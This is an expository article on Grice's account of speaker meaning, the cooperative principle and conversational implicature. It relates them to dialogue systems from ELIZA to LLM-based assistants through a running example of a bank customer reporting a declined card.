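# Grice's Cooperative Principle and the Recognition of Speaker Intent in Dialogue Systems

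## What pragmatics studies and what dialogue systems do

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics and philosophy that studies what people do with sentences on particular occasions, especially how they convey things their sentences do not state. A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Much of the theory in pragmatics goes back to Paul Grice (1913–1988), a British philosopher who taught at Oxford and later at Berkeley. Builders of dialogue systems have at various times turned his ideas into algorithms, replaced them with something simpler, or done without them.

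Suppose a customer types "My card was declined again" into the support chat on her bank's website, and the system replies, "That is correct. The bank refused a payment of £42.10 at 13:05 today." The reply is true and concerns the right card, but it doesn't help her. She already knew the payment had failed, because she was at the till when it happened. She wanted someone to find out what was wrong and fix it, although she didn't say so.

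### What the words mean and what the customer means

Anyone who knows English can tell that her five words describe a card with some connection to the speaker, that someone or something turned it down, and that this had happened before. This is the sentence meaning, which stays the same whoever uses the sentence. It does not specify which card, which day or which shop, or even that the card is a bank card. An Edwardian visitor could have used the same words about a calling card that the butler kept sending back.

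The customer's message just after 13:05 is an utterance, a particular act by a particular person at a particular time and place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) uses "context" for all the facts that can vary from one utterance to the next, such as who is speaking, to whom, and what they already believe. In a different context, a speaker can use the same sentence for a different purpose. Said to a friend across a restaurant table, "My card was declined again" is probably a request for the friend to pay for dinner.

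Semantics studies the meanings of words and sentences as types, along with the rules for combining them. Pragmatics studies utterances. The two also call for different kinds of reasoning. In an old view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in John Locke, a speaker encodes a thought in words and the listener decodes them. Decoding gives the bank only a report about a card. No rule of English turns that report into "please fix it", so a hearer has to infer the request from the evidence and may infer wrongly. In a similar example from the encyclopedia, someone invited to lunch replies, "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for." The host understands this as a refusal, although the reply does not mention lunch.

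Context matters at two points here. The bank first needs it to work out which card "my card" refers to and which refusal the customer means. The encyclopedia calls this near-side pragmatics, and the result is what Grice called "what is said", which here is roughly that the bank refused this customer's debit card at lunchtime today and had refused it before. The second point is far-side pragmatics, which starts from what is said and covers what the customer is doing by saying it (complaining and asking for help) and anything else she wants the bank to infer. For example, the sentence meaning of "again" is only that there was an earlier refusal. But if she contacted the same support desk last week, she probably also means that last week's remedy did not work, and a reply that offers the same remedy would miss part of her message.

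Theorists disagree about where semantics stops. The paper *The Semantics Pragmatics Distinction* calls the distinction "easier to apply than to explain" and notes that sixty years of writing have produced many conflicting formulations. On the view in *Semantics/pragmatics distinction*, semantics covers only the meaning that the language encodes in every context, so even working out which card the customer means belongs to pragmatics. Writers from the 1960s to the 1980s mostly counted what is said as part of semantics. For someone building a support system, the choice of label matters less than the need to both identify the right card and recognize the request. Failures at these two tasks need different repairs.

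### Four kinds of dialogue system

The oldest kind of dialogue system matches patterns in the text. The best-known example is by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, whose paper *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program that scans a message for keywords, picks the one with the highest rank, and rearranges the message using a template for that keyword. His most famous script made the program respond roughly as a certain school of psychotherapist would. The script printed with the paper is complete enough to run the card message through by hand. It contains two of the customer's words as keywords, "my" and "was", with equal rank, so the program uses the earlier one. It changes "my" to "your", looks for a word such as "mother" or "brother" later in the message, finds none, and uses a template that fits any text containing "your". The output is "YOUR CARD WAS DECLINED AGAIN". The next time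 a message reaches that template, the program uses the next formula in the list, which would have turned the card message into "WHY DO YOU SAY YOUR CARD WAS DECLINED AGAIN". It also stores a variant, perhaps "LETS DISCUSS FURTHER WHY YOUR CARD WAS DECLINED AGAIN", to print later if the customer types something with no keyword in it. None of these steps uses information about cards or banks, and "My soup was cold again" would go through the same ones. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that a restoration of the original code reproduced the published 1966 dialogue except in two places.

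Plan-based systems, developed in the 1970s, are at the other extreme. According to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), Bruce suggested in 1975 that speech acts are actions and that a program should therefore plan them as it plans any others. A program that lacks a piece of information can plan to ask for it. Allen, Cohen, Perrault and their colleagues then showed how to use the same machinery for understanding, by running the planner in reverse to work out what plan could have led a person to say something. For the card message, the chain of inferences might go like this. The customer has told the support desk about a refusal. People tell a support desk about a fault when they want the desk to act on it. The desk can remove a block on a card. A card without a block can pay for things, which is presumably what she was trying to do at 13:05. The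 program thus infers the request itself and a reason to check for a block. The drawback is that somebody has to write down beforehand what customers want, what support desks can do and which actions lead to which results.

Industry mostly built systems that fill in forms. The model was GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program whose design, by Jurafsky and Martin's account, dominated industry for more than thirty years. The designers create a form, or "frame", with blanks, or "slots", for the information a task requires, such as the two cities, date and time of a flight. From "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday", the system extracts the subject area (air travel), an intent label (one of a fixed list of tasks, here showing flights) and the values for the slots. It asks the user questions until the slots are full, then queries a database and reports the result. The simplest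 versions recognise the task with a handwritten pattern that matches "wake me", "set an alarm" and "get me up" to the alarm clock, while most use a classifier trained on labelled examples. If a bank had a frame for declined cards, its system would respond to the invented customer within a second with a sensible "Which card is it?" This works well as long as the designers foresaw her problem, but if they made no slot for earlier complaints, the system ignores her word "again".

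The fourth kind is the assistant that runs on a large language model, which by 2026 is what most people mean by AI. A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, after "so long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training uses an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next word, and whenever it is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more probable. One model with 405 billion such numbers was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

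The resulting model can continue almost any text, but continuing a request is not always answering it. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early OpenAI model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," as if continuing a list of similar requests. A model at this stage might well follow "My card was declined again" with another paragraph of complaint. Developers therefore train it further on many instructions paired with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but now only from the words of the response.

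Training on human preferences comes next. People, or sometimes another model, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the chosen one more probable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes one common method, in which developers first train a separate model to score responses in place of the human judges and then train the assistant to get high scores from it. The judges only have to compare responses, and their choices can be odd. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the prompt asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the response chosen over a bare "Yes" falsely states that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. Many current models go through a further round of training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

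When the system is in use, the developer or the bank puts standing instructions before the customer's message, and may let the model call other programs so that it can look up the card. At no stage does anyone have to write down what people want when they report a declined card. Any ability the model has to handle the unspoken request must come from other people's writing, the example responses, the judges' choices or the bank's instructions. This approach is very different from the plan-based one, and whether it works has to be tested by experiment.

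### Three questions about one reply

Suppose the bank replaces its system, and the new one replies to the same message: "I'm sorry about that. Shall I find out why it keeps happening?" Saying that this system understands the customer could mean that it has recovered what she means, that it speaks as a cooperative partner would, or that it means something by its own words. Discussions of dialogue systems often fail to distinguish these three claims. Each needs separate evidence, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Van Duijn and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their textbook, which covers the pragmatic competence of language models under behaviour and their understanding of linguistic content in a separate chapter on cognition.

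The system acts as a hearer when it works out what the customer means. The friendly reply is weak evidence that it has done so, since a programmer could easily have attached that reply to the word "declined". Varying the message is a better test. If the customer types "My card was declined again, which is a relief, because I reported it stolen yesterday", a system with a canned response will still apologize. Weizenbaum proposed a similar standard for his own program, ELIZA, writing that the crucial test of understanding is the ability "to draw valid conclusions" from what one hears, rather than the ability to keep a conversation going. ELIZA failed this test because it discarded nearly everything the user typed.

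To speak as a cooperative partner would, a system has to follow Grice's maxims, which in short means that what it says should be true, relevant, clear and as informative as the customer needs. A system can understand her exactly and still do this badly. It might work out that she wants the block removed but, on the bank's instructions, try to sell her a new card with an annual fee. The canned apology is the opposite case, a perfectly cooperative reply from a program that has recovered nothing of the speaker's intent. A system might also act too soon. Jurafsky and Martin, citing work by Shaikh and colleagues from 2024, report that language models avoid asking clarifying questions and so act on wrong assumptions about what users want. The models in that work are now old, but the textbook's August 2026 draft still presents the problem as current.

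Before experiments can settle whether the system means anything by "I'm sorry about that", we have to answer the philosophical question of what meaning something requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that, for Grice, it requires an intention to affect a hearer partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention. ELIZA printed "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED", and nobody thinks the program had any such intention. Whether a language model could have one is in dispute.

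A customer's impression of being understood does not show that a dialogue system recognized their intent, because a hearer who assumes that a reply has a purpose can find one in the output of a program that has none. Weizenbaum described this assumption in January 1966. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the remark has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker brings this assumption to the conversation, and that it maintains the speaker's sense of being understood whether or not it is true. About a year later, in his lectures at Harvard, Grice based a general theory of how hearers find unstated meanings on a similar assumption, that the other party is cooperating.

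## Meaning something by an utterance: Grice's account of communicative intention

A speaker must mean something before a hearer can work out what the speaker has left unstated. Grice (1957) explained what that involves in *Meaning*, a twelve-page paper published ten years before his Harvard lectures. Strawson and Wiggins (2001), in *Herbert Paul Grice*, recall that the paper had existed for some years before Peter Strawson, a former pupil who had become a colleague, bullied him into publishing it.

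### Spots and bus bells

Grice started from two uses of the verb "mean". A doctor might say, "Those spots mean measles," and a passenger who hears the conductor ring the bell might say, "Those three rings mean that the bus is full." If the patient doesn't have measles, then the spots did not mean measles. But the three rings still meant that the bus was full even if the conductor made a mistake and it was half empty. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots, though Grice noticed that a red traffic light fits this pattern awkwardly. Finally, we can put the message of the rings in quotation marks, "the bus is full", which makes no sense for the spots.

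Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings non-natural. Both kinds occur in the bank's support chat. A row of refused payments in the records means that something is wrong with the card or the account, just as spots mean measles. The customer's message "My card was declined again" has non-natural meaning, and would have it even if she had misread the till.

Non-natural meaning does not need a convention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* borrows an example from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson in which a woman, asked how she is feeling, takes a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. No convention gives that gesture a meaning, but she has answered the question. Grice therefore used "utterance" for anything by which a person might mean something, including gestures and drawings.

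An older theory, from the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson, explained meaning by cause and effect. Roughly, a sign has meaning if, after enough conditioning, it tends to produce some attitude in hearers and that attitude tends to make speakers use it. Grice replied that people about to go to a dance tend to put on tail coats, and onlookers tend to conclude that there is a dance, but putting on a tail coat doesn't mean that one is going to a dance in the way that three rings of a bus bell mean that the bus is full. He also objected that tendencies could at best explain what a sign means in general, not what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which he suspected was more basic.

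### Three intentions

Grice held that to mean something by an utterance, the utterer must intend the audience to believe it and also to recognize that intention. He first shows that intending the belief is not enough with the example of a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. The man intends to produce a belief and may succeed, but nobody would say that he meant, by leaving the handkerchief, that its owner was the murderer. His scheme depends on the detective not noticing his intention.

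On Grice's account, openly intending someone to believe something is still not enough for meaning it. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and he is happy for her to see that he intends it. Grice did not think that Herod thereby meant that John was dead. He took the same view of a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is, and of a man who leaves the china his daughter has broken lying about for his wife to see. In each case, someone openly lets another person know something without telling them.

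Grice compared a photograph with a drawing to find out what telling adds. Someone shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X. The photograph would have made Mr. X suspicious even if he had found it by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognizes why he was shown it. A drawing of the same scene proves nothing by itself, so Mr. X learns about his wife from it only if he thinks the artist is trying to inform him, not just doodling. Grice concluded that the artist meant something and the person with the photograph did not, because recognizing the artist's intention helps to produce Mr. X's belief.

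Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, set out the resulting definition as three intentions. A speaker S means something by an utterance if S produces it intending

1. that it produce a certain response in an audience A;
2. that A recognize intention 1;
3. that A's recognition of intention 1 be at least part of A's reason for the response.

The three intentions together make up a communicative intention. What S means depends on the response in intention 1, which is a belief if S is stating something and an action if S is asking for something. Suppose S wants a miser to leave the room. If S throws a pound note out of the window, the miser will run after it, but S has not meant anything by throwing it, because the money alone is enough to make the miser leave. If S points to the door instead, S relies on the miser's seeing what S wants.

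On this definition, only the effect that depends on recognition is part of what the speaker means. If I tell you some news and expect the news alone to make you act, your action is a further purpose of mine, not part of what I mean. If the bank's customer expected her report alone to set off a repair, as a tripped sensor does, she meant only that the bank had refused her card. If she expected the staff to help because they could see that she wanted help, she also meant it as a request. Most people who write to a support desk surely mean their messages as requests too.

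Grice saw frowning as a difficult case. An onlooker will conclude that I am displeased whether I frown spontaneously or on purpose, so recognizing my intention seems to make no difference. He answered that a deliberate frown conveys displeasure only if the onlooker takes it as an attempt to do so. An onlooker who realized that I was frowning on purpose but had no idea why would have little reason to think me displeased.

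### Reasons, causes and conscious plans

The word "reason" in the third intention excludes cases where recognizing the speaker's intention merely causes the response. Grice considered a man who, once told that a special grunt is an attempt to make him blush, blushes every time he hears the grunt and recognizes the intention. The speaker gets the planned effect through recognition, but Grice denied that the grunt meant anything, because the recognition gives the man no reason to blush. The intended response must be within the hearer's control, or at least the sort of thing that is. Beliefs are an awkward fit, since people do not simply choose them, but Grice pointed out that we can refuse to believe what somebody tells us. A hearer who recognizes that a speaker wants him to believe something can still ask whether the speaker is honest and well informed, while the man who blushes has nothing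 comparable to decide.

Hardly anyone is aware of forming three nested intentions before saying that the coffee is ready. Grice expected this objection and said he did not want to fill our talking lives with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought that speakers rarely plan explicitly what to convey, and that even an explicit plan does not settle what they mean, since a speaker who has announced that he will use a familiar word in a new way may slip back into the old one. We judge what people intend by their words much as we judge what they intend by their other actions. We presume that they intend the normal results, and when in doubt we look for the purpose that fits the situation. When a man shouts for a pump at a fire, for example, we understand that he does not want a bicycle pump without having to ask what he was thinking.

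### Strawson's counterexample

Strawson showed that a person can have all three intentions without trying to communicate. He did not specify the belief in his example, so suppose S wants A, who is thinking of buying a house, to believe that its roof leaks. S, whom A trusts, goes into the spare bedroom and dabs brown stains on the ceiling with a wet teabag while A watches through the door. S knows that A is watching, but A does not know that S knows.

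A has seen S make the stains, so he doesn't take them as evidence of a leak. But he concludes that S wants him to believe that the roof leaks, and he thinks S would not try to convince him of this unless S knew it was true. So he comes to believe it. S has foreseen and intends every step.

S therefore intends A to believe that the roof leaks, which is the first intention. He intends A to recognize this, because he knows that A can see him at work. He also intends this recognition to be A's reason for the belief, because A has watched him fake the stains and cannot treat them as evidence. Yet S has not told A that the roof leaks, or even tried to. As far as A can tell, S is faking the evidence in secret and does not know that A is watching.

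Strawson's remedy was to add a fourth intention to the list:

4. that A recognize intention 2.

S lacks this intention. He wants A to see that S is trying to convince him, but he is counting on A not to see that S wants him to notice.

The leaking roof example is contrived, but the same structure could easily occur in ordinary life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case by Dennis Stampe, in which a man playing bridge against his boss wants the boss to win and to know that he wants this. An open signal would be crude, so when he has a good hand he gives a smile that is almost, but not quite, like a spontaneous smile of pleasure, and relies on the boss to notice the difference. The boss will think that the employee hoped to pass the smile off as real and will infer that the hand is good, but the employee can still deny that he sent a message.

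### Stopping the regress

Strawson claimed that the fourth intention was necessary, not that four were enough. He remarked that the series seemed able to continue endlessly, with each new intention being that an earlier one should be recognized. Stephen Schiffer argued in a 1972 book that at least a fifth was needed, and that for any finite list of intentions someone could invent a speaker who was open at every level on the list and deceptive at the next. According to Strawson and Wiggins, the prospect of a realistic solution "began to seem poor", although Grice kept adjusting his account.

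In a 1969 paper, Grice considered letting human limits end the series of intentions, since beyond some point an intention would be too complicated for anyone to have. Neither he nor Schiffer was satisfied with this. Nobody could say where that point lay, and it would depend on how much people can hold in mind, whereas the aim was to say what communication is.

Schiffer's own remedy was mutual knowledge. Two people sit facing each other with a lit candle on the table between them. Each knows that the candle is there, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that he knows it, and so on without end. In Schiffer's definition, the speaker must intend to create a situation in which his intention becomes mutual knowledge. This rules out the teabag case, since S needs A to stay ignorant of something that S knows. Mutual belief has the same structure with "believes" in place of "knows",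 so both people can be wrong. If the candle is a good imitation, they can mutually believe that there is a candle on the table, but they cannot know it.

Grice worried that this replaced one endless series with another. Schiffer called the series harmless because ordinary knowledge already involves one. A person who knows that Berlin is in Germany also knows that she knows it, and so on. Sperber and Wilson objected that no finite mind can form infinitely many thoughts. But the series need only consist of conclusions that the two people could draw if they had to. Anyone who can add knows in this sense that 70,301 plus one is 70,302, even if they have never thought about it. Schiffer's approach is still in use. *Gricean Theories of Reference* (Warner, 2025) follows him in making common knowledge part of the definition of speaker meaning.

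In the 1969 paper Grice preferred to forbid concealment: a speaker who means something must have no hidden intention to deceive the hearer about what he is up to. Grice later admitted that the ban might look ad hoc, and Kent Bach and Robert Harnish asked why anyone should rule out this elaborate kind of deception but not plain lying. The two differ because a liar, though he hides the fact that he doesn't believe what he says, makes no secret of wanting his hearer to believe it, and the lie can't work otherwise. He is still telling his hearer something, while S with his teabag is avoiding telling A anything. Schiffer's doubt, that the ban may not exclude some of his more intricate cases, is harder to dismiss.

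A single intention that refers to itself would also rule out hidden intentions. Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, proposed that a communicative intention includes the intention that the hearer recognize the whole of that same communicative intention. Every intention in the endless series then follows from this one, and a speaker who wants to hide any part of it does not have it. Sperber and Wilson objected that to grasp a thought about another thought, we often have to fill in the second thought. If Peter believes what Mary said, and Mary said that it is raining, then Peter believes that it is raining. Filling in a self-referential intention this way would never end. But Recanati points out that we can understand "Peter believes what Mary said" without knowing what she said. He also cites Simon Blackburn's example of a lover who wants his partner to know everything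 about him, including that he wants this. This wish is easy to understand, although a full list of its contents would be endless.

Grice originally wrote of inducing a belief "by means of the recognition of this intention", and added that the apparent paradox was not a real one. Neale (1992), in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, notes that any suggestion of self-reference had disappeared by the Harvard lectures, in which Grice split the sentence into separate clauses. If Recanati is right, that was a step backwards, because separating the clauses encourages adding a fourth and a fifth.

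### Searle's soldier

*What is a speech act?* (Searle, 1965) gives a counterexample to Grice's account that concerns what the speaker's words mean. An American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War wants them to think he is a German officer and release him. He speaks no Italian, and his only German is a line of poetry he learned at school, "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" ("Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?"). He recites it firmly, hoping that his captors know even less German than he does. He intends them to recognize that he is trying to tell them he is a German officer, and to believe it for that reason. By Grice's definition, he therefore means that he is a German officer. Searle found this plainly false because the words he recites are about lemon trees.

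Searle proposed that a speaker who uses words literally must also intend the hearer to recognize his intention through the rules that give those words their meaning. This makes what a speaker means depend partly on a community's conventions, but Grice wanted to explain those conventions by what speakers mean. The Open University's *Searle's objection* describes a weaker requirement that Grice could accept, which is that the speaker's intention must fit what he *thinks* the words mean. The soldier knows that his line does not mean "I am a German officer", so he fails this test too, and the explanation still depends only on his own beliefs and intentions.

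If the soldier's army instructors had misinformed him and he believed the line meant "I am a German officer", he would count as meaning that he is one under the weaker requirement but not under Searle's. The Open University course reports that people's intuitions differ. Everyday mistakes seem to favour the weaker requirement. Someone who says "I'm disinterested in football" usually means that football bores him, even if dictionaries define the word differently, and his friends understand him.

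Searle also quoted Wittgenstein's challenge to say "it's cold here" and mean "it's warm here". Grice can explain why this is difficult without giving up his definition. A speaker cannot sensibly intend a hearer to recognize something the hearer has no means of recognizing, and the usual meaning of the words is normally the best means.

### Diaries, exams and reminders

People also seem to mean things when there is nobody to influence, as when they write private diaries or rehearse speeches in empty rooms. Grice replied in 1969 that such utterances still aim at a possible or future audience, such as the diarist herself in ten years. Schiffer suggested that some of the problem cases involve meaning only in a derivative sense. William Alston was not persuaded, and Grice's reply is strained for a railway announcer who reads out departures because it is her job and does not care whether any passenger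 believes her.

Sometimes the audience already has the belief. A pupil who answers that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 does not expect to inform the examiner. Grice therefore changed the intended response to a belief *about the speaker*. The pupil wants the examiner to think that the pupil thinks it was 1815. For reminders, where the hearer has the belief but is not attending to it, Grice required an active belief. Neale shows that the two changes don't combine well. A has invited B to dinner at half past seven, and a friend has told A that he doubts B will come. At seven A and the friend are discussing philosophy, and the friend, seeing that A has lost track of the time, says, "B will be here in half an hour." He wants A to remember the dinner, not to learn about his own state of mind. Neale suggests that the speaker need only intend the hearer to entertain the thought actively,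 whether or not he also hopes for belief. Recanati similarly requires only an intention to give the hearer some reason to believe, which other evidence may outweigh. Even this will not cover everything people do with words. Strawson thought that an umpire who gives a batsman out is following the rules of the game and need not be aiming at a response from anyone in particular.

Grice's third intention is probably the weakest part of the definition. Recanati imagines that a friend has lost sight of him in a crowd. He calls out "I am here", and the sound of his voice shows her where he is, just as the severed head showed Salome that John was dead. If the third intention is necessary, he did not mean that he was there, which is absurd. Neale makes the same point with a man who says in a squeaky voice that he can speak in a squeaky voice. Grice later defined saying something partly in terms of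 meaning it, so he would have to conclude that the man had not said it. Several of Grice's followers have dropped or weakened the third intention, and accept that Herod did communicate with Salome.

### Young children

Another objection is that Grice's account is too sophisticated for young children, who evidently do communicate. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, children communicate flexibly and effectively soon after their first birthday, but they do not show an understanding that other people can have false beliefs, the usual test of reasoning about minds, until they are about three and a half or four. By that age they have words such as "think" and "want". Deaf children with hearing parents, who often learn such words late, are also late to reason about other people's minds, and they improve once they have the vocabulary, even on tasks that need little language.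 If thinking about thoughts depends on language in this way, a theory that uses such thinking to explain language gets the order of explanation wrong.

Defenders of Grice dispute the evidence. Some experiments suggest that infants are sensitive to what others believe well before they can talk, though the extent of infants' abilities is still disputed. Michael Tomasello argues that communication before language must already have the structure Grice described. Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernández defend Grice differently, arguing that he described the task speakers and hearers perform and left open the mental steps involved, much as one can say that a machine doubles numbers without saying whether it adds or multiplies. This answers well the objection that talking feels automatic, but it helps less with one-year-olds, because a description of the task still credits them with intending their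 hearers to recognise their intentions.

Richard Moore answers by making the definition less demanding. He still holds that a hearer responds partly because she recognizes that someone is addressing her, but he doesn't require the speaker to intend this to be the hearer's reason. A one-year-old who catches her father's eye and then points at the biscuit tin is addressing him and wants him to do something. He gets up partly because he sees that she is addressing him, but she need not have any thoughts about why he gets up.

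## The cooperative principle, the maxims and conversational implicature

Grice had defined what a hearer must recognize, but had not explained how hearers recognize it when the speaker does not say it outright. He took up that problem in his 1967 Harvard lectures. In the best known of them, published as *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), he imagined two people discussing a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other says that he is doing quite well, adding that "he likes his colleagues, and he hasn't been to prison yet." The second speaker means more by the remark about prison than he says, perhaps that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are crooks. Grice coined the verb "implicate" and the noun "implicature" for this, to avoid choosing each time between "imply", "suggest" and "hint".

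Grice also wanted to settle a dispute about logic. The logician's "and" only joins two truths, but "John got into bed and took off his shoes" also seems to convey the order of events. Some philosophers concluded that ordinary words are defective, and others that they have a logic of their own. Grice thought that both sides had misdescribed the words. In his view, "and" means what the logician's symbol means, and we infer the order of events because we expect people to tell stories in sequence. Allott, in *Conversational Implicature*, uses the name Modified Occam's Razor for this policy of not giving a word a second sense if general facts about conversation already explain what people use it to convey.

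### The principle and its maxims

Conversations do not normally consist of disconnected remarks, and Grice thought they would not be rational if they did. The people talking usually share some purpose, or at least accept a direction, although in casual chat this may be very loose. His cooperative principle is that each of them should contribute what this accepted purpose requires at the stage the talk has reached. He grouped the more specific maxims under four headings borrowed from Kant:

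- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: try to make your contribution true. Don't say what you believe is false, and don't say anything for which you lack adequate evidence.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be perspicuous, which is to say clear. Avoid obscurity, avoid ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

We expect the same of people in activities other than talk. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six. If I am mixing a cake and need sugar, I don't expect salt. I don't expect an oven cloth at that stage either, though I'll need one later.

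Grice was tentative about much of this. He suspected that the maxim against saying too much was unnecessary, because surplus information is usually irrelevant anyway. He found some questions about "Be relevant" "exceedingly difficult", such as how people can legitimately change the subject. He admitted that his wording of the maxims was too narrow because it treated exchanging information as the only purpose of talk. He also noted that other kinds of maxims, such as "Be polite", might produce implicatures. He thought some maxims mattered more than others, since people criticize long-windedness less harshly than lying. He later went further and denied that false information is information at all.

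### Four ways of failing a maxim

Speakers often fail to follow the maxims, and what a hearer should conclude depends on how they fail. For example, a customer asks a human clerk at the bank's support desk whether her card will work tomorrow. The clerk knows that it won't, but replies that most customers have no trouble. His reply is true, but he has quietly *violated* the first maxim of Quantity and will probably mislead her. If he instead says, "I'm not allowed to discuss that," he *opts out*. He openly declines to cooperate in the way the maxim requires, and does not mislead her.

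Sometimes a speaker faces a *clash* between maxims. The customer asks which rule blocked her payment, and the clerk knows only that it was one of the security rules. To be more specific, he would have to guess, which would break the second maxim of Quality, so he tells her less than she needs.

Finally, the customer asks whether the bank's new app is any good, and the clerk answers, "It has a very nice icon." The clerk has *flouted* the first maxim of Quantity. Nothing prevents him from saying more, and his answer is so plainly inadequate that he can't expect the customer to miss it. To reconcile the answer with the assumption that the clerk is still cooperating, the customer infers that the clerk thinks the app is bad.

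### The definition and the hearer's reasoning

Grice's definition separates conversational implicatures from other implicatures. Someone who implicates *q* by saying *p* does so conversationally if

1. we may presume that the speaker is observing the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle;
2. we have to suppose that the speaker thinks *q* in order to make sense of his saying *p* (or saying it in those words) consistently with that presumption;
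3. the speaker thinks that the hearer can work out or intuitively grasp that condition 2 holds, and expects the hearer to realize that he thinks so.

The hearer works out an implicature from the conventional meanings of the words and their references, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this available and know or assume that they do. This last item is close to the mutual knowledge that Schiffer added to the definition of meaning.

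The reasoning then goes roughly like this. She has said *p*. I have no reason to think that she has abandoned the maxims, or at any rate the cooperative principle. She can be observing them only if she thinks *q*. She knows that I can see this, and she knows that I know she knows. She has done nothing to stop me from thinking *q*. So she wants me to think it, or is at least willing to let me, and she has implicated *q*. Hearers need not go through these steps consciously and may get the point at once, but Grice insisted that an implicature is conversational only if an argument of this kind is available.

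In Grice's first example, a man beside an obviously immobilized car tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol," and she replies, "There is a garage round the corner." She has said only where a garage is, but he knows that garages sell petrol and has no reason to think she is being uncooperative. If she thought this one was shut or had run out, her remark would be no use to him and would break the maxim of Relation. He must therefore suppose she thinks the garage is, or at least may be, open and stocked with petrol. She can tell that he will reason this way and says nothing to stop him, such as "but it closes at six." She has therefore implicated, without breaking any maxim, that he can probably get petrol there.

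In the second example, two maxims clash. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one of them would like to visit a friend if it isn't too far out of the way. He asks where the friend lives, and his companion answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." She knows this doesn't help them plan a route. She is taking part in the planning, so she hasn't opted out. She could still be cooperating if she had no evidence for naming a particular town. She knows that he can see this, and she does nothing to suggest another explanation. She therefore implicates that she doesn't know which town it is.

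The reference letter is a case of flouting. A tutor writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. The tutor isn't refusing to cooperate, since he need not have written at all. He could say more, because the man is his pupil, and he knows that people hiring a philosopher want to hear about philosophy. So he must want to convey something he is reluctant to write down, most obviously that the pupil is no good at philosophy. He expects an experienced reader of references to work this out, and he does nothing to prevent it.

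Speakers can flout the other maxims too. A man whose friend has betrayed him to a business rival says, "X is a fine friend," though everyone present knows he does not believe it. At a genteel tea party, a guest calls an absent woman an old bag, and after an appalled silence another guest remarks on the delightful weather, implicating that the first has committed a gaffe. A reviewer writes that a singer produced sounds closely matching the score of "Home Sweet Home," rather than that she sang it. The reader wonders why he avoided the word "sang" and concludes that the performance was dreadful.

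### Particularized, generalized and conventional implicatures

These implicatures are all *particularized*, meaning they depend on special features of the situation. "There is a garage round the corner" would convey nothing about petrol if the motorist had asked where to get his brakes checked. A *generalized* implicature comes with a form of words unless something in the situation prevents it. If I tell you that X is meeting a woman this evening, you will normally assume that she is not his wife, mother or sister. Grice explained this with the first maxim of Quantity, since a speaker who could have been more specific about the woman usually would have been. He noticed that the pattern is not uniform, since "I broke a finger yesterday" suggests that the finger was my own.

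A *conventional* implicature comes from the meaning of a word, so the hearer does not have to work it out from the maxims. Grice's example was "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." The speaker has said that the man is English and that he is brave. By using "therefore", the speaker also commits himself to the view that the man is brave because he is English, but Grice did not want to call the whole remark false if that view is wrong. Allott reports that some theorists deny that conventional implicatures exist.

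The message "My card was declined again" may contain two of these three kinds. The customer's request for help is particularized, because it depends on her having written to a support desk. Grice's definition covers only things that the speaker thinks, but according to Allott most theorists also count indirect requests as conversational implicatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists "again" as a trigger for conventional implicature. On that view, the customer has implicated, not said, that her card was declined before, though a theorist with a broader notion of what is said would count this as said.

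### Five features, and how far to trust them as tests

Grice derived five features of conversational implicatures from his account. The best known is that a speaker can *cancel* them. Suppose the customer writes, "My card was declined again. You needn't do anything, I just want it on my file." Her message no longer implies a request for help, and it still makes sense. But if she writes, "My card was declined again, and this has never happened before," the clerk will be confused, because the earlier refusal is part of the meaning of "again". A change of context can also cancel an implicature. If she had sent the same five words in reply to a survey about faulty cards, nobody would have taken them as a request for help.

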